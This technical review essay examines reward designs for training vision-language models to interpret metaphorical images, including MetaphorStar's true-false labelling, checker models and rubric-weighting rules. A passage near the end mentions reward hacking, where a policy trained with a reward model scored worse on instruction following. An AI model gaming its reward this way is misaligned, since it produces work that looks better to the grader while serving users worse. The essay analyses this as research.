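*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a paper on generating images of people trying on clothes, counts errors instead of using a reference. That would partly work here, because some claims, such as "A person is sitting at the desk", are wrong under every reading of the office picture. But an answer with no visible errors may still contain no interpretation.

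### Statements without a settled truth value

People who broadly agree about a picture can still disagree about some statements about it. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of generated images of human-like animal characters, two annotators marked each image as hateful or not. They agreed on 96.0% of the images, but one label was much more common than the other, so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators disagreed mostly about colours or clothing whose intent was unclear, and rarely about an explicit prop such as a noose. A third annotator's vote settled the disagreements.

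After that vote, a label with two supporters looks the same as a unanimous one, so a policy whose answer matches the outvoted annotator's loses as much reward as one that labels the wilted plant healthy.

Tone can be even harder to agree on. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, examined the emotion labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. Alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness. These figures overstate the disagreement, because one assistant named an emotion for only 184 passages, and two different labels may sometimes both fit the same passage. Agreement on the sentiment of Jiang and colleagues' pictures was 0.81 after a similar correction for chance, but they offered three broad options instead of eight emotions, and many of their pictures were advertisements,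 which are made to be understood quickly. It therefore seems safer to use broad propositions about tone, such as "The tone is negative", than specific ones, such as "The tone is sombre".

The obvious reply is to drop disputed statements, and the closest test of it in training comes from *RAR^2* (2026), by Tencent's Hunyuan team and several universities. The checker judges each answer $K$ times against every criterion. Let $\sigma_B^2$ be the variance between answers in the checker's chance of saying yes, and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance among repeated verdicts on the same answer. The share of the variation in the averaged verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

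$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K},$$

and the program drops a criterion from the reward unless $\rho$ is probably at least one half or there is too little evidence to tell. Average scores rose from 30.6 to 33.7 for a small policy and from 43.9 to 47.5 for a larger one. The comparison method averaged the same number of verdicts, so the gain came from dropping criteria and not from asking more often.

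This measures whether one model is consistent with itself, not whether people agree. When the checker always chose its most likely output, its verdicts became more stable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Disagreement between models is also an imperfect guide to whether people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with each other more on texts that divide people, so comparing models could help find disputed statements cheaply. But in the cases that *Judging the Judges* (2026) examined, models disagreed because some applied a clear criterion more strictly than others. Rewriting contested criteria doesn't reliably fix this either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), it brought the models closer to each other but no closer to people.

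Filtering out propositions that people disagree about is therefore the better version of the reply, but it does not seem to have had a comparable test in training. It would also remove many propositions about tone and intention. Those that remain would mainly state visible facts, so a policy rewarded for them would learn to describe pictures more than to interpret them.

A gentler option is to store the share $s$ of people who marked a statement true. Using that share directly as the reward does not help. If $s$ is 0.7, answering T earns 0.7 and answering F earns 0.3, so the policy learns to answer T every time, just as it would with a fixed label. The policy would have to state a probability $q$ and receive a reward such as $1-(q-s)^2$, which is highest when $q=s$. Öhman and colleagues report that, in earlier work on classifiers, training on vote shares gave probabilities closer to the spread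 of human judgements, though single labels could still do better on a standard accuracy measure. The main obstacle is labour. A single review of MetaphorStar's data would take nearly 100 hours, and collecting five opinions on every statement would take about five times as long.

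## Rewarding the model for judging the propositions itself

Once every proposition has a fixed label, training the model to judge each one true or false is the simpler of the two methods, because no second model has to grade its answers. But a policy that knows nothing will be right half the time by guessing, and this method never rewards it for writing an interpretation, which is what most users would want from it.

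Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of labelling on interpretations by training MetaphorStar. They started from three models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL series, which read text and images. The models have about 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From the prompt to the update

The prompt tells the policy to describe the picture, analyse its implication, and then reason towards an answer. The reasoning goes between one pair of markers and the answer letter between another.

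Each rollout seems to cover one proposition rather than a picture's whole list. Zhang and colleagues released training sets with one row per statement, and the project's README describes sampling several outputs for each image-question pair. The example on the model card contains a single statement: "The wilted plant in the office implies a stressful working environment." The prompt template is ambiguous, because it refers to "true-false questions" in the plural.

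When a rollout is complete, a program computes its reward:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{acc}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the letter matches the stored label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ depends on whether the rollout uses the markers correctly, and the examples below also treat it as 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and sampled five rollouts at a time.

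For example, five rollouts might judge the false proposition "The plant's wilting represents the effects of loneliness." If all five use the markers correctly, the three that answer F each get a reward of 1 and the two that answer T each get 0.5. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.245, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.22.

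Once the policy has learned to use the markers, every rollout gets the same format score, which cancels out of the advantages as a trivial proposition does. The weight $\alpha$ then only rescales the difference between right and wrong, and GRPO's normalization removes that scaling too, as *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) points out for rewards of this kind. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore no longer affects the advantages, which are the same as they would be without the format term.

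Before that, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives the same reward, 0.5, to a wrong letter in correct markers and a right letter in broken markers, provided the program can still find it. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula with $\alpha$ at 0.9 to train a model to compare answers about images. That setting would give 0.9 to the right letter in broken markers and 0.1 to the wrong letter in correct ones, which seems a better ranking.

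The program does not check the description or the analysis. A rollout might wrongly describe the plant as plastic, reason that plastic plants cannot be lonely, and answer F. It would still get the full reward, and the update would make all of its words more likely, including the mistake. *ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from physics. A model chose the correct option in a question about two pairs of magnets after claiming that one pair attracted each other, although the picture showed that pair with their south poles facing.

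In formal logic, a model can be given less reward for reaching the right verdict through faulty reasoning. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards the answer and the proof separately, so a policy that reaches the right verdict with a failed proof keeps the reward for the verdict but loses the rewards for a valid proof and for consistency. This method requires a program that can check the reasoning, and no program can check an interpretive step such as inferring from brown leaves that a clerk is overworked.

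### What a guess is worth

If a policy knows the answer to a share $k$ of the propositions and flips a coin for the rest, its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}.$$

A policy that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 70% on true-false propositions. Lucky guesses account for 30 of those 70 points, or 43% of the rewards for correct answers. On questions with six options, the same policy would score 50%, and lucky guesses would account for a fifth of its correct answers.

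In a simplified picture where the policy either knows an answer or guesses, every update also comes from a proposition on which it guessed. When the policy knows the answer, all five rollouts are right and the group produces no update. When it guesses, the five rollouts agree only 6% of the time, so 94% of those groups produce an update.

Lucky guesses don't push the policy in any consistent direction if the luck is unrelated to the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right letter 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 50% of the time, sound reasoning still earns 0.45 more on average, and over many groups the policy will move towards it. The gap would be about 0.95 in a task where unsound reasoning almost never succeeded, so guessing makes learning slower and noisier but doesn't reverse it.

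The quality of the false statements changes this calculation. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write the probability that unsound reasoning still ends in the right answer as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the policy's tendency to prefer the right option for bad reasons. With true-false propositions $n$ is 2. Let $\lambda$ be 0.5. If the false statements are so silly that a policy rejects them without understanding the picture, $s$ might be 0.9, and unsound reasoning earns the reward 70% of the time. If they match the mistakes of a hasty viewer, $s$ might be 0.2, and the figure falls to 35%, which is worse than a coin flip.

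To test this, they cut each training question in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam, down to the right option and one wrong one, then measured accuracy on the ten-option version. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% and Qwen2-7B 39.9% when the wrong option was the one each model was least likely to choose. The scores were 52.4% and 46.7% with a random wrong option, and 53.2% and 47.0% with the one each model was most likely to choose. Avoiding the least likely wrong options therefore improved accuracy far more than seeking out the most likely ones. This is convenient for interpretations, because the most plausible false readings are often ones that a careful viewer could defend.

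Training on all ten options did better still, at 58.6% and 50.1%, partly because the format then matched the test. Guo, Ge and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of options in training moved away from the number in the test, and they suspect that the policy adapts to a particular number of choices. Going from true-false letters to free text changes the format much more than going from two options to ten.

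Another way to discourage guessing is to put several propositions in one rollout and reward it only if every letter is right. Six guesses are all correct with probability $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64. But by the no-signal formula, $(63/64)^5$ plus a negligible term, 92% of groups of five then give no signal when the model guesses, almost always because every rollout fails. Rewarding the share of the six letters that are right removes most of these ties, but lets lucky guesses earn reward again.

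| Reward design, for a policy that only guesses | Average accuracy reward | Groups of five without signal |
|---|---|---|
| One proposition per rollout | 0.50 | 6% |
| Six propositions, all must be right | 0.02 | 92% |
| Six propositions, partial credit | 0.50 | 0.4% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, a policy that knows three of the six answers and guesses the others succeeds one time in eight, and 51% of its groups still provide no training signal. The rule therefore suits a policy that is already fairly good. MetaphorStar's choice of one proposition per rollout is more sensible for a weak starting model, even though it rewards lucky guesses.

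Adding a third letter for "unsure" might also help. *TruthRL* (2025) compares two rewards for questions that a model may decline to answer. When the reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, the model almost completely stopped declining. When declining earned 0 instead of −1, the model continued to decline some questions.

On true-false propositions, however, the second scheme would not discourage a coin flip, because half a chance of +1 and half a chance of −1 average to 0, exactly what "unsure" earns. If a wrong answer costs $c$, a policy that is right with probability $q$ gains by answering only when

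$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. Nobody seems to have tried this on interpretations. It would also let the model honestly mark disputed propositions "unsure", although too heavy a penalty might teach it to mark everything that way.

### MetaphorStar's results

The true-false test has 50 pictures and 492 statements, and a picture counts as correct only if the model gets every statement about it right. Zhang and colleagues explain in the README that nine right out of ten counts as a failure. Scores are therefore lower than one would expect from a test on which guessing gives 50%, and one of the older models they tested scored 0%. Guessing almost never earns credit on the test, though it is well rewarded in training.

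The other two tests use a different set of 50 pictures. In one, the model chooses the picture's implication from six options. In the other, it writes its own answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores it out of 5 for qualities such as emotional expression, rhetoric and deeper implication. The table's figures come from the paper, except those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appear only on the model card.

| Model | True-false | Multiple choice | Free text |
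|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before and after training | 20% → 62% | 48% → 64% | 2.44 → 3.06 |
| 7B, before and after training | 28% → 70% | 46% → 74% | 2.34 → 3.22 |
| 32B, before and after training | 56% → 74% | 62% → 78% | 3.08 → 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 82% | 3.38 |

The strict scoring makes the true-false gains look larger than they would if each statement counted separately. With almost ten statements per picture, a score of 28% corresponds to about 88% of individual statements judged correctly if errors are independent, and 70% corresponds to about 96%. Errors probably cluster on difficult pictures, so both per-statement percentages are probably somewhat too high. A drop from roughly 12 errors per hundred statements to 4 is still a large improvement. The 7B model could probably already judge most statements before training, so perhaps half of its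 groups initially had five correct answers and gave no training signal.

Zhang and colleagues report an average improvement of 82.6%. This appears to be the mean of the 7B model's reported relative gains on the three tests, 150%, 60% and 38%. It combines results measured as percentages of pictures with results measured on a five-point scale, so the separate results are more informative.

With 50 pictures, each one counts for two percentage points, and a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The 7B model went from 14 correct pictures to 35 on the true-false test and from 23 to 37 on multiple choice, gains too large to attribute to chance. The comparisons between models are less certain, because on multiple choice the 32B model got only one more picture right than Gemini 3 Pro and two fewer than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

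Some test pictures may also overlap with the training pictures. Zhang and colleagues state that the true-false test pictures are separate, but they do not say so for the 50 pictures in the other two tests. Those 50 come from an earlier English-language collection by two of the same researchers, one of whom also helped create II-Bench, the source of the training pictures. If the 50 were a random sample of II-Bench, three or four would be among the 100 pictures used to train the models in the table, too few to matter much. About 48 would be in the full training set, so a model trained on that set would have seen labelled statements about nearly all 50.

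### More data and other tests

Zhang and colleagues trained the three models in the table on TFQ-Data-Lite, the hand-picked set of 984 statements about 100 pictures. They also trained the 7B model on a smaller set and on the full set.

| Training set, as labelled in the paper | True-false | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| Small (0.1k images) | 48% | 64% | 3.04 |
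| Lite (1k images) | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Full (1.4k images) | 84% | 74% | 3.48 |

These sizes cannot all be right, because elsewhere in the paper the Lite set has 100 images, not 1,000. The "1k" is probably the number of statements and the "1.4k" the number of images. The released Lite set has 984 rows, and the project page describes an increase from 1,000 to 14,000 samples. If so, the smallest set would contain about 100 statements on perhaps ten images, although this is unclear from the paper.

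If that reading is correct, the first hundred or so statements produced most of the improvement in free text, from 2.34 to 3.04. A model seems unlikely to learn much about metaphor from ten pictures, but it could well learn to describe a picture before interpreting it, or to stick to the requested format. Going from the Lite set to the full set multiplied the number of statements by almost 14 and raised the true-false score by 14 points, but did not change the multiple-choice score. The policy apparently kept getting better at the task it was trained on without getting much better at choosing an interpretation.

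Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training with LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older and weaker model from a different family. Its score rose from 0% to 6% (three pictures) on true-false questions, from 16% to 34% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 17%, and from 2.06 to 2.78 on free text. So the method is not specific to the Qwen models, but it can't make up for a model that starts out poor at reading pictures.

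On ten general tests of visual reasoning, covering subjects such as mathematics and logic puzzles, the 7B model gained about 3 points on average and the 3B model 1 point. Average scores on 14 tests of visual understanding barely changed. The project's most prominent figure is the 32B model's gain of 16.2 points on MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with images. But the untrained 32B model scored only 33.6 there, below the untrained 3B model's 42.3, which suggests a problem with the baseline, perhaps in how the program read the model's answers. On the other nine reasoning tests, the 32B model gained 1.4 points on average.

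Some transfer from metaphors to other reasoning is still plausible. *Metaphor Reasoning is Meta-reasoning* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models trained on a few thousand metaphorical riddles with checkable answers improved in six other areas of reasoning. How much they improved depended on the size of the model and on how closely the riddles resembled the other area.

### Labelling against imitation

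The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, write out its reasoning for each of the 984 statements, then trained the 7B model to reproduce that reasoning.

| 7B model | True-false | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
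| Imitation only | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| Labelling only | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Imitation, then labelling | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |

Imitation did badly on the two tests with fixed answers, and on multiple choice it left the model worse than before. Zhang and colleagues explain this by entropy, which measures how varied a model's choice of the next word is. Entropy was 1.33 before training, 1.23 after labelling and 0.30 after imitation. At such low entropy, a model's rollouts resemble each other, so GRPO has fewer differences to learn from. This fits the result that labelling helped less after imitation than on its own.

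The order reverses on free text, where both models that had imitated Claude outscored the one that had only learned to label. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward wordy answers, and they may be right. But the same judge gave the 7B model its 3.22 and the 32B model its 3.94, and these scores are the paper's only evidence that labelling improves free-text interpretation. If the scores reflect wordiness rather than depth, those gains are in doubt too.

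The paper cites 96.5% agreement between GPT-4o's scores and people's, and the README gives 98.7%. The first figure comes from the researchers' earlier project, and that agreement may not hold for answers from a model trained to write at length. A few people could have settled whether the judge was reliable by reading 200 short texts from the four models without knowing which model wrote each one.

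This problem affects one comparison in the table less, because both models had learned the same wordy style. Labelling after imitation raised the free-text score from 3.34 to 3.66, which is mild evidence that labelling improves the writing itself, unless it also made the answers longer.

### Whether judging teaches writing

The prompt gives one reason to expect some transfer. It requires the policy to describe the picture and analyse its meaning before giving a letter, so each rollout contains a short interpretation. If better interpretations lead to correct letters more often, the update favours them even though no program evaluates them. There is also reason to doubt transfer, because the proposition already supplies an interpretation. A policy can learn to recognize that "the wilted plant represents an office worker" fits the picture without learning to come up with that interpretation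 itself.

The clearest evidence that learning to judge answers can make a model better at producing them comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models in two ways. One version of each model earned rewards for solving problems correctly. The other earned rewards only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, and was given equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to judge. Both versions then took six mathematics tests.

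| Model | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training to judge prepared the models for solving about as well as training to solve did, but training to solve prepared them less well for judging. On a test of judging another model's solutions, training to solve changed the three models' accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points, while training to judge raised it by 16.7, 5.9 and 5.0.

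Two differences make this result hard to carry over to pictures. First, judging a solution to a mathematics problem usually means working through the problem, which takes nearly the same skill as solving it, while a short proposition about a picture can often be judged with much less skill than interpreting the picture requires. Second, Chen and colleagues could label each new solution automatically because the problems had known answers. No program can decide whether each of the policy's own interpretations is right, which is the original difficulty, so someone would have to do it. Labelling therefore uses a fixed list of propositions written by another model, and this list may not contain the mistakes that the policy makes.

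*LLaVA-Critic-R1* is closer to interpretation because it involves images. Wang and colleagues gave a model a picture, a question and two answers, and rewarded it for naming the better answer or declaring a tie. They started from the same 7B base model as MetaphorStar and trained it on about 40,000 such pairs, labeled by people or GPT models. The model's average score over a wide range of visual tests rose from 54.3 to 57.4, though part of the gain came from two tests of judging. Without those two, it averaged 56.4, compared with 56.7 for a model trained to answer 70,000 questions directly.

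They also ran a control that MetaphorStar lacks, training the base model with a reward for format alone, so that it learned to think before answering but not which answer was better. Format alone produced only 0.4 of the 3.1-point gain in the overall average, but 1.8 of the 3.7-point gain on nine tests of image reasoning. MetaphorStar's 7B model gained about 3 points on a similar set of tests, so a good part of that gain may also come from learning to think in the required order.

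When Wang and colleagues trained the model to imitate written judgements of the same pairs, its overall average fell slightly, to 53.6. Two separate projects thus found that rewarding a model's verdicts improved its own answers to questions with fixed answers, while imitation harmed them or did little. But most of these tests require only a number, a word or an option, so they provide little evidence about whether the model would write a better paragraph about a painting.

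### Two-way choices between written answers

The closest test of writing, which uses no pictures, is *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025). It uses about 20,000 items from existing collections of human and model preferences. Each item has a request, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The method, called VMR-RLVR, presents the two answers in random order and asks the policy which is better. A program then gives a reward of 1 for naming the preferred answer and 0 for naming the other.

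The item works like a single true-false proposition, "the first answer is better". A guess has the same 50% chance of being right, and the label is the same kind of stored opinion. To avoid training on trivial items, the researchers removed those that the model already got right more than 85% of the time.

At first they trained on the choices alone. They report that the policy's reasoning about open-ended tasks improved substantially, but its answers became very short and stayed that way. The training task requires only a single letter after the reasoning, and a policy that practises giving one-letter answers may carry the habit over to other tasks. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics, where their 7B model used 1,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem after learning to judge and 4,458 after learning to solve. Such brevity is welcome in mathematics, but it may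 mean that a story or an interpretation is missing half its content.

Their remedy was to add a small amount of ordinary training on written answers. On 5% of the prompts from a general collection, the policy wrote a full answer and a reward model scored it, and this term had a weight of 0.1 against 1 for the choices:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward for choices}] + 0.1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{reward-model score for written answers}]$$

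$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the training data. The comparison models were trained only on written answers, with the same reward model and about the same amount of data and computing. All of them were then evaluated on seven tests of chat, creative writing and following instructions.

| Starting model | Before training | Reward model only | Choices plus a little reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
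| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 | +3.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 | +2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 | +0.50 |

The paper's text reports a gain of 2.6 points for the 8B model, but the gain calculated from its results is 2.30. The third model, which had no special training in reasoning, gained little. Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that the method needs a model that can already reason well, which seems a fair reading of three cases.

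Almost half of the 3.29-point difference comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. The score on a creative-writing test rose from 69.5 to 75.7. The two versions of the 14B model also trained on different prompts, and when the reward-model version used the same prompts as the version trained on choices, the difference was 1.75 points.

The extra information in the preference pairs does not explain the gain by itself. The researchers used the same pairs for direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely and the rejected text less likely without asking the model to judge anything. The 14B model then averaged 33.77, only about a point above its starting average. Language models grade many of these tests and tend to favour longer texts, but the final model's answers were about as long as those of the reward-model version, so length does not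 explain the gain either.

The experiments don't show how much the choices contribute without the reward model. They include no score for a policy trained on choices alone, or for one trained only on the small set of written answers at the low weight. A small amount of reward-model training might account for part of the improvement, particularly if the full amount does some harm through reward hacking. Such harm is a real possibility, because the 14B model scored lower on four of the seven tests after training with the reward model on the preference prompts. It lost more than five points on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

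*Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) also includes writing in the training. One role, the Critic, compares two answers about an image, and another, the Generator, writes a correction. The Critic reads the correction and judges the pair again, without seeing the Generator's own preference or the human label. The Critic is instructed not to prefer a cautious answer to a richer one whose inferences fit the image. This instruction is useful for judging interpretations too, because the safest answer is often a plain description.

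The obvious next step for a project like MetaphorStar would be to mix a few free-text interpretations into the true-false training and see whether people prefer the results. This would lose part of the appeal of true-false labelling, because a string match cannot score free-text interpretations and a second model would have to score them.

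## Checking a free-text answer against the propositions

The policy first writes its own interpretation. For the office picture, a rollout might read, "The wilted plant on this desk stands for an office worker. The mood is sombre." The checker then compares this interpretation with the six propositions.

### What the checker sees and returns

The checker decides whether the answer makes the same claim as the proposition. It doesn't have to decide whether the proposition is true of the picture, because the stored label already records that. For example, "The plant on the desk is wilted" is true, but an answer that never mentions the plant's condition should fail that proposition.

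Some designs hide the image from the checker. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, trained a model to answer questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, and gave the checker only the answer and one proposition. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, also gave the checker the question's text, but not the image, because a checker that can see the image may work out the right answer itself and credit the model with it. They tested this on responses that reasoned about a question without giving a final answer. The checker's false-positive rate, the share of undeserved passes, was 11.5% without the image and 14.1% with it.

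A checker that judges an image has to see it, and may also need the correct solution. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an image generator to draw solutions to puzzles such as mazes. The trained generator scored 85.3 on mazes when the checker also saw the correct solution, compared with 67.8 when the checker had to solve the puzzle itself. A checker of free-text answers would gain little from seeing the picture, because a proposition such as "The wilted plant represents an office worker" already states what to look for in the answer.

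The checker's instructions have to allow for paraphrase. *Autorubric* (2026), a software package for this kind of grading, prompts the model with one criterion at a time and tells it to be strict about facts "but flexible about wording". *CoCA* (2026) gives the model the whole list in one call and has it mark each item PRESENT or NOT_PRESENT. To be marked PRESENT, an answer must meet every requirement in the item, but it need not repeat every example introduced by "such as".

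Most checkers return yes or no. Yu and colleagues' checker can also give half credit, and one version of Tian and colleagues' checker quotes the sentence that supports its verdict.

### What checking costs

Checking $G$ rollouts against $K$ propositions takes $G \times K$ calls per task if the checker judges one proposition per call, or $G$ calls if it reads the whole list at once. For eight rollouts and the six propositions about the office picture, that is 48 calls or 8, whereas labelling needs no checker calls.

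Checking each rollout against each proposition takes millions of calls. Tian and colleagues have 352,938 propositions for 50,248 questions, about seven each, and sample 12 rollouts per question. One pass through the data therefore takes about 4.2 million calls to check propositions, plus 0.6 million to compare final answers with the stored ones. They allow up to five passes. Their checker has 235 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for the policy. To save time, they run the calls in parallel and limit a plain verdict to eight tokens.

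Checking the whole list in one call saves money, but less than the reduction in calls would imply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two approaches on 5,003 judgements of essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other texts. Asking about one criterion at a time cost 1.82 times as much with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 1.56 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Accuracy changed significantly in only 2 of 27 comparisons. Vethiappan and colleagues' models judged claims better when given them together, which goes against the usual argument for separate calls, that a good impression on one criterion can raise a judge's verdicts on the others. For a list of six or seven propositions, the choice probably matters little for accuracy, so the cheaper whole-list call seems reasonable.

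Checking can cost even less with a model that writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. It made all the judgements for about six cents, while the three language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. It was about as accurate as the language models on the two sets with yes-or-no criteria, though it tended to make the same mistakes. At that price per judgement, Tian and colleagues' 4.2 million checks would cost about $53 if the texts were of similar length.

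When a call fails, Tian and colleagues retry it up to three times. The simpler version of their method counts a verdict that still hasn't arrived as zero, so a network fault has the same effect on the reward as a missing claim.

### From verdicts to a reward

Suppose the developer gives weights of 3, 2, 1 and 1 to the true propositions, and 2 and 1 to avoiding the false ones.

| Proposition | The answer passes if it | Weight |
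|---|---|---|
| The wilted plant represents an office worker. | says so | 3 |
| The plant's wilting represents the effects of overwork. | says so | 2 |
| The plant on the desk is wilted. | says so | 1 |
| The tone of the picture is sombre. | says so | 1 |
| The plant's wilting represents the effects of loneliness. | does not say so | 2 |
| A person is sitting at the desk. | does not say so | 1 |

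The rollout at the start of this section misses only the proposition about overwork. It passes five of the six items, so the plain fraction is 5/6, or 0.83. It earns 8 of the 10 points, so the weighted fraction is 0.80. An all-or-nothing rule, which multiplies the six verdicts together, gives it 0.

False propositions can also carry negative weights, so that an answer loses points for making a false claim instead of earning points for avoiding it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

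$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the answer makes claim $i$ and 0 if it does not, $w_i$ is negative for a false claim, and "clip" replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. The same rollout now earns 5 of 7 points, or 0.71.

The last option is a veto, which sets the reward to 0 if the answer makes a serious error. The table compares the rules on four rollouts, where making either false claim triggers the veto.

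| Rollout | Plain fraction | Weighted fraction | All-or-nothing | Negative weights | Weighted, with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies every item | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gives no cause for the wilting | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Blames loneliness instead of overwork | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Describes a sad, wilted plant and no symbol | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

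In GRPO, negative weights for false claims have the same effect here as points for avoiding them. If an answer earns $P$ points for true claims and loses $N$ for false ones, its reward is $(P-N)/7$ under negative weights and $(P-N+3)/10$ if avoiding the two false claims earns points. An answer that says nothing therefore gets 0 under the first rule and 0.30 under the second, but GRPO's normalization removes both the added 3 and the different scale. The four rollouts have advantages of +1.43, +0.39, −0.65 and −1.17 either way. The rules differ only when the clipping takes effect, or when the developer adds another reward that depends on the scale.

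Because of the veto, the rollout that gave loneliness as the cause scores below the one that missed the metaphor altogether, even though the empty chair partly supports that reading. A veto is easier to justify for a plain visual error, such as claiming that a person is sitting at the desk.

Weighted sums have the opposite weakness, because easy items can make up for a missing central one. A rollout that never identified the worker but satisfied everything else would still get 0.70. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes one remedy, which is to group several criteria into a single item that an answer passes only by meeting all of them. If the propositions about the worker and overwork became one item worth 5 points, the rollout that gave no cause would drop from 0.80 to 0.50, level with the one that saw no symbol. Grouping stops easy items from compensating, but an answer that misses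 the cause also loses its credit for identifying the worker. The dependencies that Lv and colleagues use are a compromise, because such an answer keeps its credit for the symbol.

The number of propositions of each kind also acts as a weight. If a list has six propositions about visible facts and one about tone, weighting them equally makes the facts count six times as much as the tone. One alternative is to average within each kind first and then across kinds. *Visual Jev Rewards* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tried this on generated images that people had ranked. Averaging by kind agreed with people on 65.1% of 126 pairs and the ordinary mean on 63.5%, a difference of only two pairs.

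### Partial credit and groups without signal

An all-or-nothing reward gives 0 to three of the four rollouts above, and on a harder picture it would give 0 to all of them. Suppose a policy satisfies each of six propositions with a probability of 0.7, independently. It then satisfies all six only 12% of the time, so 37% of groups of eight rollouts contain no complete success and provide no training signal. With the plain fraction as the reward, a group provides no signal only if all eight rollouts satisfy the same number of propositions, which happens in about 0.02% of groups. Real rollouts tend to fail the same propositions, so ties would be more common than this, but the difference would still be large.

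Liu and colleagues look at the same problem through pairs of answers. If $q_k$ is the probability that an answer satisfies exactly $k$ of $K$ items, then the share of unequal pairs that an all-or-nothing reward puts in the right order is

$$\frac{2q_K(1-q_K)}{1-\sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}.$$

For the policy in this example, the share is 28%, and the remaining pairs tie at 0. Scoring by the fraction of items satisfied would order every such pair correctly if the verdicts are right and the items matter equally.

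They also trained two image generators with each kind of reward, either a single true-or-false verdict on the whole image or the share of items satisfied. On GenEval, which tests whether generated images match their descriptions, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.66 before training, 0.68 after training with the single verdict, and 0.77 after training with the share of items satisfied. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.68, 0.70 and 0.79, respectively. The two rewards came from separately trained checkers, so a better checker may explain a small part of the second reward's advantage.

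In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine finds better passages. With a binary reward for finding a passage that contains the answer, all eight rollouts earned zero in 18.34% of groups, so those groups carried no training signal.

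Groups in which every rollout succeeds carry no signal either, and these seem to have been much more common. Before training, the team sampled eight rewrites per question and computed several rewards from the same search results. The binary reward varied within only 6.5% of groups. If both figures describe similar groups, all eight rewrites succeeded in about three-quarters of them. This is plausible for an easy task, since searching with the original question already returned an answer among the top ten results 83% of the time.

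The graded reward combined two parts. The first scored how many of the top passages contained the answer and how high they ranked, and deducted points for rewrites that changed the question or were badly formed. For the second, a model scored each rewrite from 0 to 2 on four criteria, including whether it kept the original intent. The team derived these criteria from experts' comments on about 100 rewrites.

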